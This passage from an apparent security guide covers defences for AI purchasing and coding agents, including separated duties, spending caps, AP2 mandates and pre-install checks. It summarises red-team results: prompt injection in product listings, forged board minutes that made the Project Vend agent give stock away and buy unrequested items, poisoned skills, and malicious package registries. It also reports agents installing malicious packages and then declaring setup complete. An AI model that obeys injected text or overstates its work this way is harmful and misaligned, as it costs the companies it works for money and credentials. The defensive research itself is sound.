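A company can keep most of the persuasive text away from the agent by having suppliers fill in a form instead of sending a sales letter. For the lamps, the form might ask for unit price, delivery date, brightness, warranty in months and certificate number. The harness would accept only numbers, dates and choices from a list, so suppliers could not insert instructions or best-seller claims. Ordinary code can then rank the bids. If the company wants the cheapest lamp that meets its requirements, a short sorting program will find it every time. GPT-4.1-Nano did not always do so, even when instructed to favour price.

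A form doesn't prevent suppliers from giving false numbers. It can also mislead, because a form with no field for the warranty leaves the warranty out of the comparison. Someone at the company should therefore choose the fields before seeing any bids, without help from a supplier. If the agent fills in the form from suppliers' emails, the model still reads their text, so an injected instruction could change what the agent enters.

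Sellers gain no advantage from bidding quickly if nobody compares offers until a deadline has passed. The harness can collect the bids and show them to the agent all at once. Their order can still influence the agent's choice, and the usual remedy is to shuffle them. Shuffling is fair to the sellers on average but doesn't make any one choice better. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Llama-3.1-8B from their comparisons between models because it chose the first option about 97 percent of the time. With shuffled bids, an agent built on that model would pick lamps more or less at random.

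Repeating the comparison with the bids in different orders shows whether order affects the choice. If the winner keeps changing, the agent has no stable preference and a person should look at the bids. A consistent winner is less informative, because the same supplier claim can sway every run. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with a strong best-seller claim in all 144 trials, so ten more runs would only have made the operator more confident in a choice that one sentence had produced. A second model from another company can help, since Claude Sonnet gave much less weight to such claims, but it can't supply missing information. In Li's experiment, a second recommender, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choice as the first in all 120 exchanges.

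Forms and repeated comparisons don't verify that the supplier is who it claims to be. Khan and colleagues found that models often treat a well-known organization's name and its web address alike when the two look similar, and warn that an impostor could exploit this. The company should check a supplier's registration number in an official company register and look up a certificate with the body that issued it. It should find those sources itself, because a link in the bid may lead to a page that the supplier wrote. A supplier can also set up a comparison site, so advice that the agent finds online may not be independent.

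Such a check ties a bid to a legal entity, which makes it harder for a seller with a bad record to return under a new trading name. It can't show that the products are good, and a fraudster can register a real company. It also fails if someone breaks into a genuine supplier's mailbox and sends bids from it. None of the seven experiments measured how much such a check helps a purchasing agent.

The agent that reads the offers doesn't need to be able to pay. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the same agent did both, so a manipulated description could lead directly to a payment, and an agent could buy from the first business that replied. If the company gives the comparing agent no card, shop login or mailbox, a successful injection can change its recommendation but can't make a payment. A separate ordering program would receive a supplier's number from the approved list, a product code and a quantity.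 The comparing agent's written reasons can help a person who reviews the purchase, but, like any notes from a research session, they should not reach an ordering agent.

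## Placing orders and making payments

Once the company has picked a lamp, the ordering program has to turn a supplier number, a product code and a quantity into a delivery and a payment. Most companies already have several checks on this process, which they introduced long before AI agents to prevent theft and mistakes by staff. Many of these checks depend on different people doing different steps, so a company that gives an agent a buyer's login can lose several of them at once, even if its rules stay the same.

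### From request to payment

If the chosen lamp costs €24, forty cost €960. First, whoever is responsible for the office budget confirms that the budget can cover this amount. Next, the purchasing system searches for the seller in the supplier master, the company's file of approved suppliers with their addresses and bank accounts. If the seller is there, the buyer sends a purchase order, which commits the company to buying a set quantity of a product at a set price.

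When the boxes arrive, a receptionist counts the lamps and enters the number in the system as a goods receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department compares it with the purchase order and the goods receipt (a three-way match). If the supplier delivered 38 lamps and billed for 40, the documents differ by €48, and accounts holds the payment until someone explains why. Accounts then pays into the bank account listed in the supplier master, even if the invoice names another one.

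### When an agent inherits the buyer's account

Under separation of duties, the person who creates an order can't also confirm its delivery or approve its invoice. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys to purchasing. Companies don't always follow it. *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue*, which draws on Nanda's work advising companies on purchasing software, describes a buyer who both created orders for services and confirmed that the supplier had done the work. Auditors flagged the gap, but it wasn't fixed.

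An agent that takes over such a buyer's login inherits the same gap. Nanda adds that agents usually work through service accounts, which are meant for programs rather than people. He says the reports companies use to find staff with conflicting powers don't cover these accounts, but gives no figures on how common this is. The table shows the worst case, in which one agent holds every power involved in a purchase.

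| Check | Who usually does it | What an agent with every power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The budget's owner | Charge the lamps to another department |
| Approved supplier | Whoever maintains supplier records | Add a new seller to the list |
| Purchase order | The buyer | Order 400 lamps |
| Goods receipt | Reception or the warehouse | Confirm a delivery that never came |
| Invoice | Accounts | Approve the bill for that delivery |
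| Bank details | A person who phones the supplier | Replace the account number with one from an email |

The fraud in the last row doesn't require a break-in. Fraudsters have long sent accounts clerks letters claiming that a supplier has changed banks. If an agent reads suppliers' documents and can edit the supplier master, a fraudster only has to get such a letter past a model. The three-way match doesn't help if the agent wrote the purchase order and the goods receipt and the fraudster wrote the invoice, because all three documents will match even if the forty lamps they list never existed.

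The company restores the separation by giving each step its own credential. The ordering program can create orders, but only with suppliers already in the master. Reception confirms deliveries. Ordinary code can do the matching, which only involves comparing numbers. A named person changes bank details after calling the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived. Nobody has to read every order, because people handle only deliveries, which staff have to receive anyway, and changes of bank account, which are rare.

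Cloud services come with no boxes for a receptionist to count, so the team that asked for the servers can instead confirm that they exist and that it is using them. Nanda also recommends giving the agent its own identity in the purchasing system, with limits by product group, budget and supplier that someone reviews each quarter. He would have the system stop automatically when someone approves an invoice before the goods could have arrived.

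### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tried something close to replacing the second person with a second agent in Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat service. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and avoid ordering far more than the machine could hold. They also stated that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. These limits were only text, which the model had to weigh against its customers' messages. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money.

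Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering, and compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic still gave it no payment interface, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic also required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and lists this among the changes that helped most. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and procedures all changed during the same months and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts.

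The second agent was a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided on Claudius's financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, so a pair like this is a poor substitute for separation of duties.

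Wall Street Journal reporters tested both versions for three weeks in late 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which To Vima republished in full, gives a first-hand account. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and answered customers, while Stern unpacked deliveries and filled the machine. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

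The second version had the newer Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, and for a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a PDF giving the business's purpose as bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with forged board minutes suspending the CEO's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the documents to the CEO, which accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because so much text had accumulated. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

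The journalists were trying to break the shop, so their success doesn't show what ordinary customers would do. Still, a phone call to one of the supposed board members would have exposed the forgery, just as a phone call exposes a false change of bank details. A purchase limit could have stopped Claudius from buying the PlayStation, but not from giving away every snack in the machine. An agent that can grant discounts, refunds or credit needs limits on those as well.

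### Spending caps

The simplest spending cap limits each order, so it is easy to get around by placing several smaller orders. If an agent may spend up to $1,000 per order without review and nothing tracks the total, it can place forty orders of $950 and spend $38,000 without review. This could happen even without an attacker if the agent got stuck in a loop and bought the same printer forty times.

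A cap of $5,000 per supplier per week stops the agent after five orders, at $4,750, because a sixth would bring the total to $5,700. But the cap applies to each supplier separately, so if the agent places five orders with each of eight suppliers, it again spends $38,000 without exceeding any limit. A fraudster who controls several registered companies could cause this, and so could an overeager agent that responds to a refusal by trying the next supplier on the list.

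An overall cap counts orders to all suppliers. If the company sets it at $10,000 a week, the agent can place only ten orders, because an eleventh would bring the total to $10,450.

| Limits in force | Suppliers used | $950 orders that pass in a week | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 an order | One | 40 | $38,000 |
| The same, plus $5,000 per supplier per week | One | 5 | $4,750 |
| The same two limits | Eight | 40 | $38,000 |
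| The same two limits, plus $10,000 a week overall | Eight | 10 | $9,500 |

Because a weekly cap resets, an agent limited to $9,500 a week could still spend $38,000 in four weeks. The cap gives someone time to notice the spending, but it is more useful if reaching it also stops the agent until a person has reviewed the orders.

The code that keeps the total has to count an order when the agent places it, because the invoice may not arrive for a month. For a one-year cloud contract, it should count the full €36,000, not just the first monthly bill of €3,000. It also has to handle several copies of an agent working at once. If two copies check the total after nine orders, when it stands at $8,550, each sees room for another $950 order, and together they push the total over the limit to $10,450. The usual solution is to reserve the money before sending the order, so that the second copy sees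 the reduced balance. These safeguards fail if the agent can edit the total or raise its own limit.

### Recording authority in a mandate

A shop or a bank can't see the caps in a company's own systems. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a buyer attach limits to a purchase in a form that others can check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates the current version, 0.2, to April 2026 and says that it added support for purchases made while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that work on AP2 will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords.

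In AP2, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy and on what terms. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether that secret key was used to sign the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods. The payment mandate goes to the businesses that handle the money and states the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge. Both contain a hash of the cart that the shop has signed. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the cart changes. A thief who steals the payment mandate for forty lamps can't use it to pay for a laptop, because the hashes won't match.

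A closed mandate authorizes one finished cart or one exact payment, and the user signs it when they will be present to complete the purchase. If they won't be present, they sign an open mandate, which sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find.

If the office manager is present, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it. The agent then passes the details to what AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface, a screen that shows the manager what they are about to authorize. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Once the manager approves, for example with a fingerprint, it signs both closed mandates. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and starts the payment. Signed receipts then go back to the agent.

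If the manager wants to leave, the trusted surface shows the limits instead, and the manager signs two open mandates. They might allow forty lamps of any of three models, from either of two shops, for at most €1,200 in total, until Friday. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent has filled a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the limits on goods, and the credential provider checks the limits on payment. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that either can return an error and bring the manager back to approve the final purchase.

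| | User present | User not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished cart and its payment | Limits for a later cart and payment |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, with the user's key or one held by the agent's provider | The agent, with its own key |
| What the shop and the wallet check | The user's approval, and that the cart is unchanged | The same link to the cart, the agent's authority, and every limit |

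Limits in a mandate are much firmer than the limits in Claudius's instructions, because the code that enforces them belongs to businesses the agent doesn't control. They are also fairly rigid. The standard limit on goods is a list of acceptable product codes, so the manager can authorize three known lamps but not "any lamp that is bright enough" unless someone defines a new type of limit.

AP2 has both kinds of spending cap from the printer example. An "amount range" limits a single payment, and a "budget" limits the total of repeated payments under one mandate. Each mandate has its own budget, so eight mandates of $5,000 would still allow $40,000, and the company needs its own cap across all mandates. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless they have a receipt showing that the first failed. AP2 allows wallets and card networks to refuse overlapping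 mandates but doesn't require them to.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets an agent sign its web requests so that the receiving server can tell they are authentic, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, which was written when AP2 was still at version 0.1. AP2 also carries what the user authorized and under what conditions. A shop that has only the signature can tell that it is dealing with the company's real agent, but not whether the company wants 40 lamps or 400.

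Neither protocol replaces a company's internal checks. Nanda points out that common purchasing systems such as SAP and Oracle don't issue AP2 mandates, and a mandate can't show that anyone counted the goods when they were delivered.

### Valid signatures on bad choices

A signature proves that the holder of a key approved a record, but not that the purchase was a good idea, because the agent did its reading and choosing before anyone signed. AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits in the mandates to keep the damage small when an agent chooses badly.

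*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of a shopping agent built on AP2, argues that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. The study was small, with ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on AP2's own sample software, using small Gemini models from the same line as the samples' default. They put manipulative text in product descriptions.

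In one attack, the text contained an instruction to look up another customer's saved payment methods, and the attack worked in 90 percent of 50 attempts. A second attack used an instruction to change the cart, for example by raising a price or adding an item, and worked in 56 percent of 50 attempts. The third used a false statement that the cheaper product was out of stock or discontinued, with no instruction, and the agent recommended the more expensive one in 73.3 percent of 90 attempts.

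The researchers reached these rates after improving the wording over several rounds, and the first attack initially succeeded in 32 percent of attempts. Success also varied widely by model, with the false claim about stock working in 41.1 percent of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 1.2 percent on Claude Opus 5. The protocol's vendor accepted the payment-method leak as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when Louck and colleagues published.

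They attacked the sample for a user who is present, and its mandates contain no limits. The user still sees the final cart and, if attentive, could spot an extra item. The false stock claim is harder to catch there because the cart contains a real product at its listed price.

Louck and colleagues also tested two of AP2's limits by running the carts from successful attacks on 27 models through AP2's own checking code. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments that the attack had redirected. A ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total still matched the one on display. AP2's list of acceptable products should catch an extra that appears as a separate item, though the test didn't include that limit. A tight ceiling rejected all 567 carts in which the agent had switched to a more expensive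 product, but a generous one would not reject them all.

Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses across all of AP2 and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build their own test system, so the list shows what is possible, not how often it happens. In one of their examples, a user signs a mandate that names a marketplace, but a seller the user never sees supplies the goods. A company that puts a marketplace on its list of allowed payees may in effect be approving every seller there.

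To counter false claims about stock, Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has stated a budget. In their tests, this rule flagged all 68 carts that the attack had changed. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product when the user had given no budget, and none of the 8 when the user had. They say that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection, but that seems true only of a tight budget. The office manager's €30 limit would again let the agent buy a €29 lamp instead of the €24 one without asking.

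The company can avoid this by setting the ceiling after it has compared the bids. Once the sorting code has found a suitable lamp at €24, a mandate for €960 is too low to buy the same number at €29 each.

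## Choosing and installing software packages

Most software packages are free, so a company's spending caps don't stop an agent from installing them. The maintenance agent can add a package to the booking application with a single command, which can give a stranger as much access to the machine as the agent has. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

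### How installing a package runs its author's code

When the maintenance agent installs a package, the package manager also downloads every other package the first one needs. Some packages include a script that runs during installation, for example to compile code for that type of computer. Other code runs later, when a program imports (loads) the package. Both kinds of code can read whatever the agent can, including the database password and the developer's administrator key.

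The company also has to trust many people besides whoever wrote the package it chose. Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) found that installing an average npm package meant relying on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers (cited in Bagmar and Saraf, 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*).

Bagmar and Saraf say an installation is secure only if the package name is the one the developer intended, the files come from a trusted source, and the version has no known, unpatched vulnerability. A package can have the right name and still do harm. In 2022 someone published a package on PyPI under the name torchtriton, which the machine-learning library PyTorch already used for an internal package. People who ran the standard installation got the public package, which stole keys from their machines.

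A package's name, source and version each need a separate check. A program can compare the name with those of popular packages, the source with a short list of approved registries, and the version with a public database of vulnerabilities. These checks take much less work than reading the package's code, but they can miss a malicious package that has an original name and no reported problems.

### Twelve attacks through setup instructions

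Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents make such checks unprompted. They built ordinary-looking Python projects and put an attack in the files an agent reads during setup, such as the README (the project's instructions) or the list of dependencies. They told the agent that the user had just copied the project, and asked it to install the dependencies and check that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security.

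In June 2026, researchers ran twelve scenarios on nine pairs of harness and model. The harnesses were Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent counted as catching an attack only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing the package. Each pair had 30 runs in five of the scenarios and 10 in the others.

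The table shows how many of the nine pairs caught each attack in at least 90 percent of their runs. It has thirteen rows because the researchers put one untrusted registry at two addresses.

| What was wrong | Attack | Pairs that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Obvious misspelling in the README | 9 |
| Name | Misspelling in the dependency list | 9 |
| Name | README and dependency list disagree | 9 |
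| Name | Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 6 |
| Name | Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 5 |
| Name | 377 misspelled names in one file | 3 |
| Name | Error message suggests an unrelated package | 9 |
| Source | Private registry also offers a fake copy of a public package | 5 |
| Source | Untrusted registry at a public web address | 3 |
| Source | Untrusted registry at a local address | 1 |
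| Source | Untrusted registry hidden in the dependency list | 1 |
| Source | Build file redirects the installer to an untrusted registry | 3 |
| Version | Known vulnerability | 0 |

Every pair of coding agent and model handled simple misspellings of package names well, but plausible variants were harder. Cursor installed the variants in 28 of 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code installed them in 11, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 in 7. Across the four scenarios that each swapped one package name for another, agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of 1,080 runs.

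Most agents paid little attention to where a package came from. Many companies run private registries, so an instruction to add one looks routine, and Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models treat it as a configuration detail. In one scenario, the project needed a package that only a private registry had. That registry also offered a fake copy of pytest, a popular testing tool, with a very high version number. Python's package manager, pip, compares versions from all the registries it is configured to use and takes the highest, so it installed the fake though the agent never chose it. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. All the Claude Code and Copilot pairs avoided installing the fake in every run, though models that split up the installation did so to prevent version conflicts, not because they were suspicious.

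Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reliably caught every attack on the package source. When given the untrusted local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it, inspected it, and found code that searched for keys and tokens. In a failed run, Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package without inspecting it and reported that setup was complete.

The vulnerable-version scenario covered ten widely used packages, and each project specified a version with a published vulnerability that a later release had fixed. All nine pairs installed the vulnerable version in all 30 runs, even though the models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly.

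The error message fooled none of the agents, which noticed that the package it suggested was missing from the project's own lists. They trusted the README and the dependency list far more, although anyone who can get a change into a project can edit those too.

The scenarios with ten runs used only one project each, so another registry or build file might give different results. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people, who might have missed many of the same attacks. Newer models have come out since June.

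### The same model in another harness

How safely an agent installs packages depends on its harness as well as its model. Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 identical copies of the project with the untrusted local registry and changed only the harness. It caught the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6, tested with a registry at a public web address, did better in Copilot CLI, catching the attack in all 10 runs there and in none of the 10 in Claude Code.

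They think Opus did better in Claude Code because that harness pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute Sonnet's success in Copilot CLI to built-in instructions that tell it to be cautious about unfamiliar web domains. Both explanations are plausible, but the harnesses also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not isolate any one difference. A company that changes its harness should test its agent again, even if it keeps the same model.

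Security instructions in the request helped only with the danger they named. With three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, increasingly specific instructions about package sources raised detection of the hidden registry from 0 to 93 percent but had no effect on how the models handled vulnerable versions. A separate instruction to check versions raised refusals by Sonnet 4.6 from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. An operator who relies on instructions therefore has to anticipate every danger.

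### Why a warning after installation is too late

In 68 of the 91 runs in which an agent tried to install a package using the wrong name, it flagged the problem afterwards. A malicious package could have copied the developer's keys by then. Uninstalling the package wouldn't undo that, so someone would have to replace every credential it could have read.

A warning after installation is more useful for a vulnerable version, because the flaw causes no harm until someone exploits it and the developer still has time to upgrade. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installation in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairs of model and coding tool never did.

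Some package managers print warnings, but an agent may not pass them on. For example, npm checks for known vulnerabilities after each installation. In a test with 20 vulnerable packages, Opus 4.8 relayed npm's warning every time, while GPT-5.5 did so only once.

Models can often recognize a bad package when asked to check. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package from the untrusted registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it found the problem all 10 times, but the review would have been much more useful before installation.

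### A check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each pip install command in Claude Code before it runs. The program blocks the command and tells the agent why if it finds any of these problems:

- the name closely resembles that of a popular package
- the package doesn't exist on PyPI
- the package first appeared less than 30 days ago
- the command uses a registry outside an approved list
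- a dependency file contains a hidden registry
- the command changes the installer's configuration file
- the version has a known vulnerability that another release fixes

The program applies fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. It caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. It missed the one in which an error message suggested a package, because that package exists on PyPI and nothing about it looks unusual. The models had caught that attack every time, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

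The researchers built the program for these scenarios, so the result doesn't show how well it would stop an attacker who had studied it. They also ran its name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. The checks wrongly flagged five, including tomli, whose name is one letter longer than that of another real package, toml. The false alarm rate could be higher for obscure packages, which they didn't test.

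A larger limitation is that the program reads only the install command. Some tools install everything listed in a project file, so no package name appears in the command. Bagmar and Saraf say a finished version should check every package the package manager is about to install. This would also cover indirect dependencies, which the agent never names.

### Names that models invent

A coding agent can also get a package name wrong without any misleading instructions, because language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The installation then fails, which does little harm by itself. But an attacker can ask popular models many coding questions, collect the invented names, and publish malicious packages under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

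Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist. Commercial models have improved little. Open models may have caught up, though Churilov tested only one.

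These rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. They also relied on old lists of package names, and checking the live registries instead lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

The rate also depends heavily on the request. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models ordinary programming tasks and found no invented packages in 1,134 samples. When the requests named obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of 600 samples contained a package that didn't exist, though in many of those cases the mistake started with the user's request. All of these studies examined single responses, whereas an agent can search the registry or correct itself when an installation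 fails.

Attackers have used invented package names, but not often. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which would be attractive targets because one malicious package could reach users of several models. Only about 1 percent of all the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov accidentally published a list of some of the names during that time, but the listed names were no more likely to be registered than the rest. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and one more became a malicious package after the experiment.

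Checking that a package exists protects against a wrong name only until someone registers that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a test of coding models that run on a user's own computer, in which a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The rest existed but had suspicious descriptions or other details. One was "skimage", which is easy to confuse with the real package scikit-image. A flag doesn't prove that a package is malicious, but an existence check alone would have let through every flagged package that was on PyPI.

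*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches for install commands and lets the model complete only package names on a given list. In tests with five models, it reduced invented names to zero and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. The operator needs control over how the model generates text, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. A list of packages the company has approved is safer than a list of everything on PyPI, which would include attackers' packages.

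### Instructions the agent already trusts

Some coding agents load skills, which are files of instructions, such as a team's coding conventions, that apply to many tasks and that developers share online. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered a skill so that agents would use a package chosen by the attacker. The test package, awesome_request, replaced requests, a popular library for fetching web pages.

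A plain recommendation in the skill often led models to use the attacker's package. On one set of coding tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used it 87.5 percent of the time, and 100 percent after the researchers used other models to improve the wording. The least affected model, Phi-4-mini, used it 35 percent of the time. The improved wording was less effective on popular Stack Overflow questions, where the rates across five models ranged from 21 to 62 percent.

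The researchers also ran the altered skills through eight scanning setups. Two identified them as malicious, one rated them low risk and five found nothing. When they rewrote a skill using the scanners' feedback, one of the two that had identified the skills as malicious no longer flagged it, and the other rated it only as suspicious. The rewritten skill still worked in about 66 percent of attempts on the model they tested.

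All five models were fairly small open ones, and the researchers measured only whether the package name appeared in the model's output, without installing anything, so the results may not carry over to commercial agents. The attack worked almost as well when the skill used simple disguises, such as splitting the package name into parts, but failed when the name was hidden too well. Searching skills for package names would therefore miss some attacks. The results suggest checking the install command, which has to contain the whole name however the skill is worded.

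An attacker can also take over a machine without using a malicious package. Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated this in June 2026 with a repository (a shared project folder) that contained no malicious code, and described the attack in *clone this repo and i own your machine*. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, the agent installed the requirements, hit an error, and ran the fix given in the error message. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), this started a script that fetched text from a DNS record (an entry in the internet's address directory) and ran it as a command. The attacker then had remote control of the machine with all the developer's permissions.

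The final command wasn't in the repository, so reviewing the repository wouldn't have revealed it, and the attacker could change it at any time. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the command was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated". Agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests had refused to act on an error message, but that message named a package missing from the project's own lists. In this attack, the suggested fix was a step in the project's documentation.

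The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work. A pre-install check wouldn't stop it, because none of the packages needs to be bad. Running unfamiliar projects in a sandbox without real credentials would limit the damage, as would restricting which addresses the sandbox can reach.

### Old versions

An agent working from memory may choose a version that was current when its model was trained. Singla and colleagues (2026), whose results Bagmar and Saraf report, examined 117,062 dependency changes. Agents selected a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46 percent of cases, compared with 1.64 percent for people. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of projects, so the gap doesn't prove that agents would do worse at the same task.

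Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often agents choose outdated package versions, whether or not these have a known vulnerability. They wrote 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency and ran each three times. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29 percent). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another harness, OpenCode, did so in 54 of 139 (39 percent).

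| Where the dependency came from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, accounts for most of the outdated versions. Developers list ready-made build steps in a file, and no install command looks up the newest version of each step. The agents relied on memory and wrote version 4 of a common step when version 7.0.1 was current. Without GitHub Actions, the rates of outdated versions fall to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. Both models did best where they used a package manager command that automatically finds the latest release.

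Sharma and colleagues wrote a program, also called YUL, to correct this. Before the agent saves a dependency file, YUL looks up each listed package in its registry. If a version is outdated or a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and reports the problem to the agent, along with the latest version if there is one. With YUL running, 39 of 42 outdated choices by Opus (93 percent) and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek (96 percent) ended up at the latest release.

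DeepSeek sometimes mistook YUL's corrections for a prompt injection because they mentioned versions newer than its training data. It flagged a possible injection in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub Actions, and two corrections failed as a result. OpenCode had passed on the corrections without identifying their source. Claude Code tells the model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, and Opus followed them without objection. An agent that is properly wary of text from unknown sources needs some way to recognize its operator's own controls.

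Sometimes an older version is the right choice. One task involved an old version of Java, and both agents usually chose an older release of the programming language Kotlin that would work with it. A rule that requires the latest release needs an exception for cases like this.

### New releases that nobody has examined

Always installing the latest release is also risky because an attacker may have just published it. In 2026, someone released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for calling language models. Bagmar and Saraf, citing the Python Software Foundation's incident report, say these versions were downloaded over 119,000 times in under three hours. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

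Most of the checks described so far would have missed this attack. The package had the right name and came from the usual registry, and a vulnerability database can't list a malicious release before someone has found it. Bagmar and Saraf's age check uses the date the package first appeared, not the date of each version. YUL could have made matters worse, because if an agent had chosen an older, safe version of LiteLLM during those three hours, YUL would probably have directed it to the malicious one.

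A waiting period avoids this by ignoring any release until it has been public for some time, such as a week. Sharma and colleagues object that such delays keep a project on old code for longer. They cite a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues, which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. But a week is short compared with the time between versions 4 and 7 of a build step. The delay is mainly a problem when a new release fixes a vulnerability that attackers already know about.

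The company can use the newest release that is at least a week old and has no known vulnerability. If every release that old is vulnerable and a newer one contains the fix, a person decides whether to install the newer one early. The one-week wait is an example, not a figure taken from research. Waiting one day would have avoided the LiteLLM releases during those three hours, but a longer wait gives people more time to find malicious code that is better hidden.

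Suppose the booking application uses a calendar library. Version 3.1 is 300 days old, 3.2 is 40 days old and 3.3 came out yesterday. An agent working from memory chooses 3.1 every time.

| Situation | Always take the latest | Wait a week, with an exception for fixes |
|---|---|---|
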